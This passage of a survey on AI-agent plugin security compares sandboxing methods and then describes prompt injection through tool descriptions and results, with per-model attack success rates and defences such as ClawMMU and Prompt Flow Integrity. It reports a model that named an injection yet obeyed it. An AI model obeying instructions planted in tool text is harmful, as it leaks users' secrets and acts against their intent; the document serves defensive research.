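Better scanners would still only show whether a plugin is malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) treats the amount of authority a plugin has as a separate question. It cites a comparison of scanners by Koc and colleagues, who observed that a skill with harmless content can still be risky if it grants too much authority. It also cites Nöther and colleagues, who found that most of 473 popular skills would carry out a malicious action under some configuration. They had searched for harmful configurations, so this does not mean that most popular skills are dangerous as installed. A scanner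 could correctly pass a weather plugin that has no malicious code but can read every file the user owns. Anyone who later took over its developer's account could then use the next update to read those files.

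## Software sandboxes and hardware-enforced isolation for plugins, 2025 to 2026

A sandbox limits what a plugin can reach, so it can contain a malicious plugin that a scanner has missed. In a software sandbox, an operating system kernel, a language runtime or another program enforces the boundary. In hardware-enforced isolation, the processor or chipset checks each access against tables that privileged software sets up. Despite these names, every boundary described below depends on both software and hardware.

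### How the two depend on each other

A local plugin already runs behind hardware-enforced isolation, because the MMU keeps it out of other programs' memory. For files, the hardware only ensures that the plugin can reach the disk only through the kernel, which allows or denies each request. A software sandbox makes the kernel apply stricter rules, which would be useless if the plugin could bypass the kernel.

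Hardware isolation depends on software in turn, because the MMU and the IOMMU enforce whatever tables the kernel gives them. If the kernel maps the wrong page, the hardware allows access to it.

A virtual machine adds a second set of tables, which the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) writes. Suppose the mail program from the earlier example runs in a virtual machine. The virtual machine's kernel maps virtual page 2 to page 900, as before, but page 900 is now part of the memory the hypervisor has assigned to the virtual machine. The processor looks up page 900 in the hypervisor's table and finds physical page 5,300, so virtual address 8,200 leads to the byte at 5,300 × 4,096 + 8 = 21,708,808. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel can rewrite its own table but not the hypervisor's.

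A container gives a group of programs their own view of files, processes and the network, but it has no second-level page table, and the programs' system calls still go to the host's kernel. A microVM, a small virtual machine with few emulated devices, has its own kernel to handle those calls.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes for coding agents by whether they share the host's kernel, rely on a language runtime or have a separate kernel. Of the 22 products it compares, 12 use only a separate kernel, seven use only a shared one, and three use a language runtime or a mixture. The comparison leaves out the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex and other major coding agents. When Prasakis counts those, he finds that shared kernels and language runtimes dominate.

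### Kernel rules: seccomp and Landlock

Linux offers many system calls that a typical program never uses. With seccomp, a program can install a filter that makes the kernel refuse particular calls from that program and any program it starts. This exposes less of the kernel to an attacker looking for a flaw.

A seccomp filter receives the number of the system call and the values passed directly with it. When a program opens a file, one of those values is the memory address of the file's name, and the filter cannot read what is stored there. It can therefore refuse all attempts to open files, but cannot allow one file and refuse another. This restriction is deliberate, because a program could otherwise change the name after the filter checked it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining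 it with other controls.

Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a program without administrator rights restrict itself to certain folders and network ports, which seccomp can't do. The weather plugin could have access to only one folder and port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses. But Landlock's network rule covers only the port, so the plugin could still contact any web server that uses it.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two features with a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox that handles cases the kernel's fixed rules cannot cover. When the weather plugin tries to connect to a server, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor, which copies the destination address from the plugin's memory and checks the copy against a list of allowed addresses. If the address is allowed, the supervisor makes the connection itself using the copy, so the plugin cannot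 substitute a different address after the check. Lin, Yan and colleagues proposed the same precaution for messages from a graphics card.

One network address can serve many websites, so Sandlock can also restrict the site, the path and the type of web request. For encrypted traffic, this works only if the sandboxed program accepts a certificate that lets a local proxy read its requests. Otherwise, Sandlock can check only the address and port.

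Permissions can change while a program runs. For example, the agent runtime can allow network access while an installer downloads packages, then withdraw it before running tests that don't need it. Sandlock can also hold a program's file changes separately until the runtime accepts or discards them. An IOMMU has no similar feature, because an allowed write from a device goes straight into memory.

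Sandlock adds little overhead. On a desktop computer, a simple command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, about 5 more than without it. In Docker, the best-known container system, it took about 44 times as long. Redis, a widely used database, handled 75,200 writes a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76% of its normal speed.

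A short message and its reply sent through the supervisor took 55 microseconds instead of 20 when both ends were in sandboxes. A thousand exchanges would take an extra 35 milliseconds, which hardly matters for an agent that waits 100 milliseconds or more for each response from a model.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or connect to a forbidden server, and all ten had the intended result. The checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but none was a determined attempt to break out. The design relies on the host's kernel, so a flaw there could expose the whole computer. Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM for services that run hostile code from many customers.

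They also suggest that an MCP server could run each of its tools in a separate sandbox. This would help an honest server that has to run untrusted code, but a malicious server would not use the sandbox. To contain a malicious server, the agent runtime has to start the server itself inside a sandbox, which Sandlock also allows.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact format for programs that run inside a language runtime instead of directly on the operating system. The runtime gives each program its own block of memory and prevents it from reading or writing outside that block. The program can only call functions that the runtime provides, so it cannot make system calls directly. A standard set of these functions, WASI (WebAssembly System Interface), covers files, environment variables and similar resources.

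A WebAssembly plugin starts with no access to files or the network, much as a device with its own IOMMU table starts with no mapped memory. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this isolation to examine tools before installation. The scanner gives a tool selected environment variables and one folder, and blocks or controls network access by default.

The protection depends on the language runtime. A flaw in the runtime could give a plugin whatever access the runtime's process has, which on a desktop might include all the user's files. Restricting that process with kernel rules would reduce this risk.

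Compatibility is the larger difficulty, because most MCP servers are ordinary programs. Of the 30 small test programs that Tan and colleagues prepared, 12 ran directly as WebAssembly and three through an adapter. The other 15 ran as ordinary programs, and the counts for each programming language suggest that these were the complete MCP servers. The scanner can start such servers and record their messages, but it does not confine them, so Tan and colleagues recommend adding an operating system sandbox.

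They also tried 100 popular MCP projects from GitHub, mostly as ordinary programs. They found a usable version of 91 and completed a basic scan of 35. Most of the rest failed to build or start, which reflects how developers package MCP servers more than it reflects on WebAssembly. The median scan took 3.2 seconds, including building and starting the server, so it doesn't measure WebAssembly's overhead.

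Few of these plugins could work without any permissions, so someone has to decide which permissions each plugin should get. Tan and colleagues found descriptions of 1,127 tools in 71 of the projects, and 886 of the tools (79%) had at least one sensitive capability. The most common was network access, which 500 tools had, while 204 could use files and 62 could run other programs.

Restricting permissions does not control what a plugin does with the data it is allowed to read. The researchers placed recognisable values in environment variables, files and tool inputs, then ran 33 of the servers again. In 12 of them, at least one value appeared in output that a model would receive. Some of these cases were harmless, such as an error message that repeated an invalid input.

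### Containers and gVisor

A container can hide the user's home folder from a plugin and limit the plugin's use of memory and the network. The container usually runs from an image, a set of files that includes the programs and libraries the plugin needs. Someone has to build and update this image.

The host's kernel enforces all the container's restrictions, so a serious flaw in the kernel can expose the host and every other container on it. A container also cannot protect anything placed inside it, as the NemoClaw results of Pirch and colleagues illustrate.

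gVisor puts another program between the container and the host's kernel. This program, the Sentry, receives the container's system calls and handles many of them itself, like a kernel that runs as an ordinary process. The Sentry makes only a limited range of calls to the real kernel. An attacker who took control of it would still be in a restricted process and would normally need a second flaw to control the host. The disadvantages are slower system calls and problems with programs that rely on details of Linux that the Sentry does not reproduce.

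Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes using gVisor to protect nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. He reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so one new connection per response would add at most 1% to the response time. gVisor also adds 20% to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. Maiti considers this acceptable because his agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, but an agent that compiles large programs would be affected more.

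These figures are best treated as estimates, because Maiti does not explain how he measured the overhead. He presents the work as a 90-day deployment, but when he describes its stages, he lists gVisor as part of a system the company was still moving to. The three virtual machine versions that the company introduced during those 90 days did not use gVisor.

The design adds protections that gVisor does not provide. Each agent can connect only to approved destinations, and its passwords and keys stay in a separate container. When the agent calls a service, a proxy in that container adds the required password or key to the request. A malicious plugin therefore cannot copy these credentials, but it may still be able to send harmful requests through the proxy, which would make the proxy a confused deputy. Limits on the destination, size and number of requests reduce the damage.

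The last layer labels untrusted text and instructs the model not to follow commands in it. Maiti calls this layer the most brittle of the four because it works only if the model follows that instruction. The other three layers apply regardless of what the model writes.

### MicroVMs

A plugin in a microVM makes its system calls to the microVM's own kernel. If it exploits a flaw in that kernel, it gains control of the microVM but not of the host. To reach the host, it would need a flaw in the hypervisor, the processor or the program that emulates the microVM's devices. Emulating fewer devices leaves less code to attack.

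Firecracker, a microVM system, runs customers' code on Amazon's cloud services Lambda and Fargate. Wang and Zheng put its start-up time at about 100 milliseconds. That delay is short for a plugin that runs all day, but noticeable for an agent that starts dozens of short commands a minute.

The hypervisor controls access to whole resources, such as a block of memory, a virtual disk or a network connection. It cannot easily allow access to one file on a virtual disk and refuse access to another, because the microVM's kernel organises the files. The host can share a single folder instead. The microVM's kernel can also apply finer rules, but a plugin that takes over the kernel can remove those rules.

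Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for running Claude Code on a Mac. At startup, SideKernel automatically shares the current folder with the microVM. Other files can enter only with the user's approval, and a proxy on the Mac keeps the agent's login details outside the microVM.

Prasakis accepted some risks to make the system convenient. The agent can read, change or delete anything in the shared folder. It can also reach the whole internet unless the user blocks everything except the model's service. A malicious plugin could therefore copy a private project to an attacker's server without breaking out of the microVM.

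SideKernel also copies the user's Claude Code plugins into the same microVM as the agent. The microVM protects the rest of the Mac from a malicious plugin, but not the agent or the other plugins. Giving each plugin its own microVM would separate them, but would use more memory and take longer to start.

Convenience matters because many people do not use a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 people who used coding agents (38%) currently ran them in a sandbox, and 35 had never done so. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight reported trouble with networking, eight with setting up their tools again and seven with sharing files. Prasakis recruited people mainly through his professional contacts and university, and a third worked in security, so the results may not represent users in general.

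SideKernel passed 19 of Prasakis's 23 tests of useful features, the same number as Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product from Docker. Three other systems passed 12 each. Prasakis designed the tests himself, and they do not measure speed or security.

### Confidential virtual machines

An ordinary hypervisor can read the memory of its virtual machines. A confidential virtual machine prevents this, so its contents remain private even if an attacker controls the host's operating system. An enclave protects part of a single program in a similar way.

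*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts the agent runtime, the model and third-party applications in separate confidential virtual machines. It uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, in which the hypervisor still assigns memory and processor time, but firmware checks the hypervisor's changes. The firmware has about 27,000 lines of code, while the hypervisor, which no longer has to be trusted with the virtual machines' secrets, has about 300,000.

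The design is for companies that don't trust one another or the device's owner. A model developer, for example, might want to run a model on a customer's phone without letting the customer copy it. Before sending the model, the developer can ask for attestation, a signed record of the software that the virtual machine started with.

The researchers tested the design on a small prototype board because no processor with this architecture was on sale. They ran a chatbot and a travel planner with two small language models. In the case with the largest overhead, the median time for a query rose from 93.45 seconds with ordinary processes to 98.25 seconds with confidential virtual machines, an increase of 5.14%. The overhead compared with ordinary virtual machines was at most 2.52%.

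Running the model on a slow processor took nearly all of this time. The tests also used only two virtual machines, one for the agent and one for the model. They therefore do not show how much a separate virtual machine for each plugin would slow an agent down.

The extra protection mostly keeps the plugin's secrets from the host, but a user worried about malicious plugins mainly needs to protect the host from the plugin. The host still runs the code that provides the virtual machine's devices, and a flaw in that code could expose the host, as it could with a microVM. The host's security software also cannot inspect the plugin's memory. Attestation can confirm which software started, but not whether that software is harmless.

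The protection is more useful for the agent's own secrets. If the agent runtime is in a confidential virtual machine, a plugin that takes over the host's kernel still cannot read the runtime's memory. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from the processor's timing and similar effects.

### The boundaries compared

The start-up times in the table come from Wang and Zheng, who measured Sandlock and Docker and gave approximate figures for gVisor and Firecracker. The last column assumes a flaw in the software that enforces the boundary.

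| Boundary | What makes the check | Trusted computing base | How finely it can grant access | Cost | What a flaw can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | MMU for memory, host kernel for files | Processor, host kernel | Everything the user's account can reach | About 1 ms to start | Whole computer |
| Kernel rules (Sandlock) | Host kernel and supervisor | Processor, host kernel, supervisor | A folder, a server or a type of web request | About 6 ms to start | User's files, or the whole computer if the flaw is in the kernel |
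| WebAssembly | Language runtime | Processor, host kernel, language runtime | A folder, an environment variable or a single function | Many plugins need adapting | Everything the runtime can reach |
| Container (Docker) | Host kernel | Processor, host kernel, container software | A folder or a network | About 300 ms to start | Whole computer and other containers |
| gVisor | Sentry, then host kernel | Processor, Sentry, host kernel | Similar to a container | About 200 ms to start; file reads 20–40% slower | A restricted process on the host |
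| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Processor for memory, host software for devices | Processor, hypervisor, device emulation | A shared folder, virtual disk or network connection | About 100 ms to start | Host process or whole computer |
| Confidential virtual machine | Processor and firmware, with host software for devices | Processor and firmware for its secrets; also host software to protect the host | Similar to a microVM | Up to 5.14% longer per query on a prototype | Its secrets, or the host |

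No isolation method is best on every measure. Kernel rules are fast and can be precise enough to limit the weather plugin to one server, but they leave the host's kernel exposed. A microVM protects the host's kernel better but needs extra rules to stop the plugin from misusing its network connection. Developers can combine the two by applying kernel rules inside a microVM and filtering its network traffic from outside.

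Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs. He does not rank microVMs against rule-based sandboxes such as Landlock, because which is stronger depends on the attack. That seems right for plugins, since one that steals credentials through ordinary system calls may do more harm in a microVM with a shared home folder than under strict kernel rules.

### When an agent's sandbox needs an IOMMU

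Some agents need direct access to a physical device, such as a GPU for running a model or processing video. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, device passthrough can let it use the GPU at close to full speed. The driver inside the virtual machine then controls the GPU and supplies the memory addresses it uses.

The hypervisor's page tables restrict only the processor's memory accesses, not the GPU's. Malicious code in the virtual machine could therefore direct the GPU to read or overwrite the host's memory, unless an IOMMU confines the GPU to the virtual machine's memory. *VFIO*, the Linux kernel's documentation of its passthrough system, calls DMA "by far the most critical aspect" of keeping such an arrangement secure.

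The IOMMU does not separate plugins inside the same virtual machine. The GPU's IOMMU table usually covers all of that machine's memory, so a plugin that controls the GPU may be able to reach the agent's data.

Passthrough also changes where a flaw in the GPU's driver does harm. A container normally uses the GPU through a driver in the host's kernel. GPUBreach attacked such a driver and gained control of the host even though the IOMMU was on. With passthrough, the driver runs in the virtual machine's kernel, so the same kind of flaw should give an attacker control of the virtual machine, while the IOMMU and hypervisor still protect the host.

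Linux also has a passthrough mode that works without an IOMMU, which the kernel documentation describes as being for cases where unsafe DMA is acceptable. A program can use the device directly, but nothing confines the device's transfers, so the mode is unsuitable for an untrusted plugin. For confidential virtual machines on Arm's architecture, secure use of GPUs depends on an extension that was still to come, according to Abdollahi and colleagues.

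### Why an IOMMU cannot confine the weather plugin

The weather plugin does not control a device. Whether it sends a city name to the forecast service or a stolen key to an attacker, it makes a system call, the kernel copies the text into a network buffer, and the driver maps that buffer for the network card. When the card requests the buffer, the IOMMU finds a valid entry and allows the transfer.

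The IOMMU's table records which memory the network card may use, but not which program supplied the text or where the packet is going. Blocking the card would stop the theft but also cut off every other program that uses the network.

When a plugin reads a private file, the disk writes the file's contents into memory that the kernel has mapped for the disk, and the kernel passes them to the plugin. The IOMMU allows the write because the memory is mapped for that disk. Only the kernel or another program that can identify which plugin made the request can apply a separate rule to that plugin.

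An IOMMU still protects the computer from a malicious network card or disk while the plugin runs. It becomes part of the plugin's own sandbox only if the plugin can control a device that uses DMA.

### Settings that weaken either kind of boundary

A sandbox with correct code can still be misconfigured. A microVM that shares the user's whole home folder gives a plugin most of the access it would have without the microVM. A list of approved servers offers little protection if it includes a file-sharing site where anyone can open an account.

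Settings can also differ between computers that are supposed to be identical. An audit of Maiti's group of nine machines found serious faults on three, including credential files that any user of the machine could read and 12 keys stored in one agent's start-up file. The company fixed these faults the same day. Lists of approved servers also have to be kept up to date, because the network address behind a web service can change.

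Hardware-enforced isolation also depends on correct setup. The motherboards in note VU#382314 had an IOMMU, but their firmware reported protection as active without setting it up properly. Sandlock avoids one version of this problem by not running at all, rather than running with weaker protection, if the Linux kernel lacks the features it needs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration left test environments connected to the internet when the company believed they were closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends verifying a sandbox's isolation before every evaluation and keeping the keys for the model's service outside the sandbox.

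An administrator can easily test a sandbox by running a harmless program inside it that tries to open a forbidden file or contact a forbidden server. Testing an IOMMU directly is harder, because it requires a device that can request memory it should not reach, and few computer owners have one.

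## What a confined plugin can still do through the text it returns

Even a perfectly sandboxed weather plugin, which can contact only one forecast service and open none of the user's files, must return text to the model to be useful. The model may treat part of that text as an instruction and act on it with tools the plugin cannot use, such as email. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't violate the sandbox's rules. The runtime sends the email with the user's permissions, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

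The model reads a tool's description and its results, and it also reads the server's description of each input while it fills in the arguments. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), the software between the server and the model usually passes on all three unchecked.

A tool's description can do harm even if the model never calls the tool. In an example from *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), a user asks an agent to transfer money between two accounts, and the description of an unrelated backup tool leads the agent to add an email to its plan. If the user reviewed the agent's calls afterwards, the malicious tool would not appear among them.

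### How often models comply

Shaikh and Montaruli tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using 11 frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and, for comparison, one direct connection to the model. Each agent had a legitimate server with five working tools and a malicious server. The attacks succeeded in 2,113 runs, or 22.9%. Because the tools really ran, the researchers could see how far each attack got. In 64.9% of the successes the agent only made the attacker's tool call, in 23.0% it also contacted the attacker's server, and in 12.1% it delivered a secret.

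The choice of framework made little difference. Nine had attack success rates between 23% and 26%, and the researchers found no deliberate defence in their code. They sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all five.

The choice of model mattered far more, as it had when Pirch and colleagues attacked OpenClaw. Attacks succeeded in 49.7% of runs with Amazon Nova Pro, 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4% with Claude Fable 5. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes described the text as a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

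### Permitted messages and the limit of the comparison

A confined plugin can still mislead the agent through the text it returns, much as the graphics card in GPUBreach misled its driver without leaving its permitted buffers. A tighter sandbox would not block that text.

Programmers can fix a driver because they can define what a valid message is. They can do the same for some plugin results. If the runtime accepts only a whole number of degrees and one of five words for the sky, the weather plugin has almost no room for an instruction. But many plugins return emails, documents or web pages, and no check on length or format can determine whether a paragraph of prose contains an instruction.

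The IOMMU allows or blocks a memory access based on the address and a permission bit, regardless of what the bytes mean. No comparable test separates instructions from data in ordinary language. For example, "Check the forecast again before you travel" is information for the user, but an agent planning the trip could reasonably treat it as an instruction.

The model cannot ignore every instruction from a plugin. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a tool's documentation has to change the agent's behaviour, because the agent learns from it how to use the tool. They contrast models with the processor's no-execute bit, which marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs it as code. A model that separates instructions from data correctly 99% of the time still fails in the other 1% of cases,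 which an attacker can exploit.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical version of this argument. A language model converts trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of internal representation. If both kinds of text are equally common, any test that guesses which kind a representation came from has an error rate of at least ½(1 − *d*), where *d* measures how far apart the two sets of representations are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If *d* is 0.98, even an ideal test is wrong 1% of the time.

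Some overlap is certain for single words, because a word like "the" starts with the same representation in a user's request and in a plugin's result. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the overlap exists deeper in the model, where representations also reflect the surrounding text. Their result does not cover models built to keep the two kinds of text apart, or systems in which a separate program decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

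### Training and filtering

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text, or scan the text before the model reads it. Both approaches work with existing agents and add no approval requests. Attacks' low success rates against recent Claude models are strong evidence that training helps, especially since the frameworks contributed little to the protection.

However, those rates come from a fixed set of scenarios, and a real attacker can keep adjusting the text. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers got past most published defences by tuning their inputs to each one. Even at a success rate of 0.4%, an attack on the 26,000 agents that AIR says its fake skill reached would succeed on about 100.

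Filters have done less well. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that applies the commonly recommended checks to tool descriptions. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The programmer Simon Willison is sceptical even of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade" (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025).

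### ClawMMU's four checks

Other designs accept that the model can be fooled and use ordinary software to decide which actions it can take. ClawMMU, published in October 2026, takes its name and method from the MMU. It bases its decisions on where text came from, which software can record exactly, and ignores the wording.

The design is for agents that keep long-term memory. Each piece of text carries a label that records its owner, the tasks that may use it, the sources behind it and its authority. The lowest authority is Evidence, which the model may read but which cannot justify an action. The highest is Policy, for content the owner has approved. A small trusted part of the runtime checks these labels at four points. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate them with a forged invoice that contains an attacker's account number:

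- **Map** labels text when it enters the context. The invoice came from a tool, so it enters as Evidence.
- **Derive** labels whatever the model writes to storage. A summary of the invoice is also Evidence, because derived text gets the lowest authority among its inputs.
- **Reload** checks text that comes back from storage. If the owner has reported the invoice as forged in the meantime, the runtime no longer trusts the summary's stored label.
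- **Authorize** checks the arguments of a tool call. The account number traces back to the invoice, so the runtime refuses the payment unless the owner approves it.

The third check uses counters. The invoice's counter starts at 0, and the summary's label records that value. Reporting the invoice as forged raises the counter to 1, and the mismatch shows that the summary depends on a withdrawn source. The runtime keeps the current counters outside the agent's saved states, so restoring an old state does not make the summary valid again.

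The fourth check covers the values in a call but not the model's decision to make it. If the user has supplied two accounts, malicious text could still lead the agent to pay the wrong one. ClawMMU also does not guarantee that private text stays confidential.

Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues have not yet built the system, so they report no measurements. They plan to test how many attacks it stops, how long the checks take and how often the owner has to approve something. Whether people would use it may depend on the number of approvals.

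### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, built and tested a design that splits the agent in two. The trusted agent receives the user's request and can use every tool, but does not see untrusted text. When a tool returns a web page, the runtime stores it and gives the trusted agent only a reference, such as #DATA1.

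If the task requires something from the page, such as the date of a conference, the trusted agent passes the question to an untrusted agent with very limited access. The answer also comes back as a reference. The trusted agent can put that reference in an email, and the runtime replaces it with the date when it sends the email. Before untrusted text goes into a sensitive operation, the runtime warns the user and shows where the text came from. It also asks the user for approval if the trusted agent wants to follow instructions in the text.

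Kim and colleagues tested Prompt Flow Integrity with four models from 2024 on AgentDojo, which covers work such as email, banking and travel, and on a second set of tasks that use operating system commands. Without protection, attacks succeeded on 39% to 81% of the AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model, and on at least 94% of the command tasks. With Prompt Flow Integrity, the attack success rate was 0% for every model.

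The attack success rate was zero partly because Prompt Flow Integrity counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever the runtime warned the user, since the user could then refuse. A user who approves warnings without reading them would be less safe than this result suggests. An agent that asked permission for every tool call also scored 0%. The number of warnings is more informative, because Prompt Flow Integrity needed 1.49 per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for the agent that always asked.

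Protection also reduced how many tasks the agent completed. In the comparison of agent designs on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent completed 81% of tasks, but only 12% without an attack also succeeding. Prompt Flow Integrity completed 62%, all without a successful attack. It took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. On the command tasks, both time and tokens more than tripled. About three-quarters of the 108 failures the researchers examined came from models mishandling the references or asking the untrusted agent poor questions, so the drop in completed tasks might be smaller with newer models.

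A more serious limitation for plugins is that Kim and colleagues assume developers implemented their tools correctly, and they exclude supply-chain attacks on tools. The trusted agent's instructions include the list of tools, so a malicious tool description could reach the agent directly. The tests are therefore good evidence about a benign plugin that fetches a malicious web page, but not about a malicious plugin.

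Some designs deal with descriptions separately. *ACE* (2025) fixes the agent's basic plan so that malicious descriptions cannot alter it and later results cannot add steps outside it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) examines a rule that withdraws tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. Withdrawing only the malicious server's tools is not enough, because that server's description can still make the agent misuse a trusted server's email tool. Withdrawing every tool except the user's own email tool works in the case analysed. But agents read descriptions at the start of a session, so this rule would leave them with almost no tools from the beginning.

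### Four security properties for MCP

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) defines what a secure system should guarantee, whatever mechanism it uses. The examples in the table apply these definitions to the weather plugin.

| Property | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool integrity | At every call, the tool's definition is identical to the one the user approved | The weather tool's description changes after approval |
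| Data confinement | Data does not pass to a less protected group of servers without explicit permission | The agent includes private calendar entries in a weather request |
| Privilege boundedness | The agent's permissions stay within both its own grant and what the active tools declare | The agent deletes files while using only the weather tool |
| Context isolation | Information from one server does not influence a request to another without permission | A weather result changes the recipient of an email |

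Tool integrity is the easiest to check. When the user approves a tool, the runtime computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's definition. Before each call, it computes the hash again and compares the two. This check is nearly as mechanical as an IOMMU lookup, but it misses a description that was malicious from the start and a server that changes its code but keeps its description.

Context isolation comes closest to closing the text channel but is much harder to enforce. Acharya and Gupta consider detailed tracking of information through a model intractable, so their proposed MCPShield system labels whole messages. Strict context isolation would also stop the agent from emailing a forecast to a colleague until someone had authorised that flow of information.

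MCPShield compares 12 existing defences and finds that none covers more than 34% of its 23 types of attack. Its own design combines four layers of defence and covers 21 types, or 91%, but this figure comes from matching the layers to the attacks on paper, because the system has not been implemented. The estimate of 4 to 9 milliseconds per call is also based on figures for separate components. The paper leaves out attacks on the model's own reasoning, and one of the two uncovered types is the poisoning of long-term memory, which ClawMMU addresses.

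### A summary of trusted and untrusted sources

Labels are simple when each text has one source. But if a user asks for a summary covering next week's meetings, from a trusted calendar, and the weather, from an untrusted plugin, the model writes new sentences that may draw on both.

A summary usually gets the most restrictive combination of its sources' labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that text derived from both trusted and untrusted sources counts as untrusted. For private text, only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chen may read a calendar, and Ben, Chen and Dita may read a budget, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of both. *SPA* (2026) applies the same principle so that an attacker cannot make untrusted text count as trusted by having a model rephrase it. One insufficiently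 trusted argument is then enough to block a tool call.

ClawMMU is stricter because it counts the model itself as a source with the lowest authority. A summary of the user's own notes is therefore also labeled Evidence, even if no plugin was involved. To get a colleague's address for an invitation, the agent may have to take it from the original calendar entry, whose label has not changed.

Prompt Flow Integrity can keep the two sources separate within one document. The trusted agent writes the part about the meetings and inserts the forecast by reference. This works less well if the user wants the agent to move whichever meeting the rain would disrupt, because that decision requires both sources. The forecast would then probably have to enter the trusted agent's context, with the user's approval.

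Restrictions accumulate as an agent works, a problem known as label creep. According to Kolluri and colleagues, earlier systems with such labels completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls divided among several agents. Using more agents and connecting them directly slowed the spread of restrictive labels, but even the ideal arrangement did not prevent it. An agent that handles long tasks therefore needs some way to lift a label.

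An agent can ask the user to vouch for a text. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten things to do, and if the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without needing ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo, their agent needed human intervention up to 1.9 times less often than an earlier design. But a user who overlooks one bad item gives it the same authority as the other nine. Like Kim and colleagues, Kolluri and colleagues assume that the tools themselves are trustworthy.

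*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) has a disposable copy of the agent read the untrusted text and return only an answer in a fixed format, so the main agent's label does not change. No attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected trials, and the agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of its tasks. Malicious text can still make the copy choose a false answer that fits the format.

A third approach attaches fewer labels. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal attention, which governs how much each word draws on earlier ones, to estimate which inputs affected an output. In a test with an agent, this removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy that used the remaining labels still blocked all 34 attack calls. But Xu and colleagues tune the method to miss a small share of real influences, so it gives up some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

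Permissions can also apply to individual values. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system in which the agent may take the name of the file to repair from an error log, but not approval for the repair. In 400 programming trials, the system allowed no unauthorised actions, and the agent completed the task safely in 231 (58%).

### Who writes the policy

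A driver can request a precise IOMMU entry because the buffer for the next transfer is already determined. A program can rarely determine an agent's next step in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps, whose fixed purposes let developers list the permissions each app needs. An agent's purpose can change with every message. If a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project, it needs write access only to that issue's comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and its context may already contain untrusted text.

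Kim and colleagues wrote the policies for their tests by hand. In normal use, they would let developers declare whether their tools' results are trustworthy. This is convenient when developers are honest, but a malicious one could use it to exempt a plugin's text from protection. Kim and colleagues suggest that an app store could review these declarations.

ClawMMU requires someone to review every argument of every tool and decide which arguments need checking. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues think the main remaining risk is an argument wrongly marked as safe, and they do not yet have a solution for reviewing large numbers of tools.

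Analysing a plugin's code could give reviewers better information than reading its description. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that is described as only writing files but also reports usage statistics. Their method automatically finds such effects and checks that the developer has sandboxed them. It still depends on a written policy that defines which effects are acceptable.

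### Keeping three abilities apart

Willison advises users not to let one agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three, and he argues that nobody can reliably stop a model from following malicious text. Users can apply this rule today without labels or a new runtime.

The rule is hard to follow with plugins. Willison notes that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and that a single GitHub server could read public posts, read private projects and publish the result. Even the weather plugin meets two of the three conditions, because it returns untrusted text and sends its arguments to an outside server. Installing it in an agent that can read the user's email adds the third, access to private data.

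The rule would also exclude some of the most useful agents. An email assistant that can read incoming mail and reply already has all three abilities. And the rule addresses only theft, so an agent with no way to send data out could still delete the user's files after reading a malicious result.

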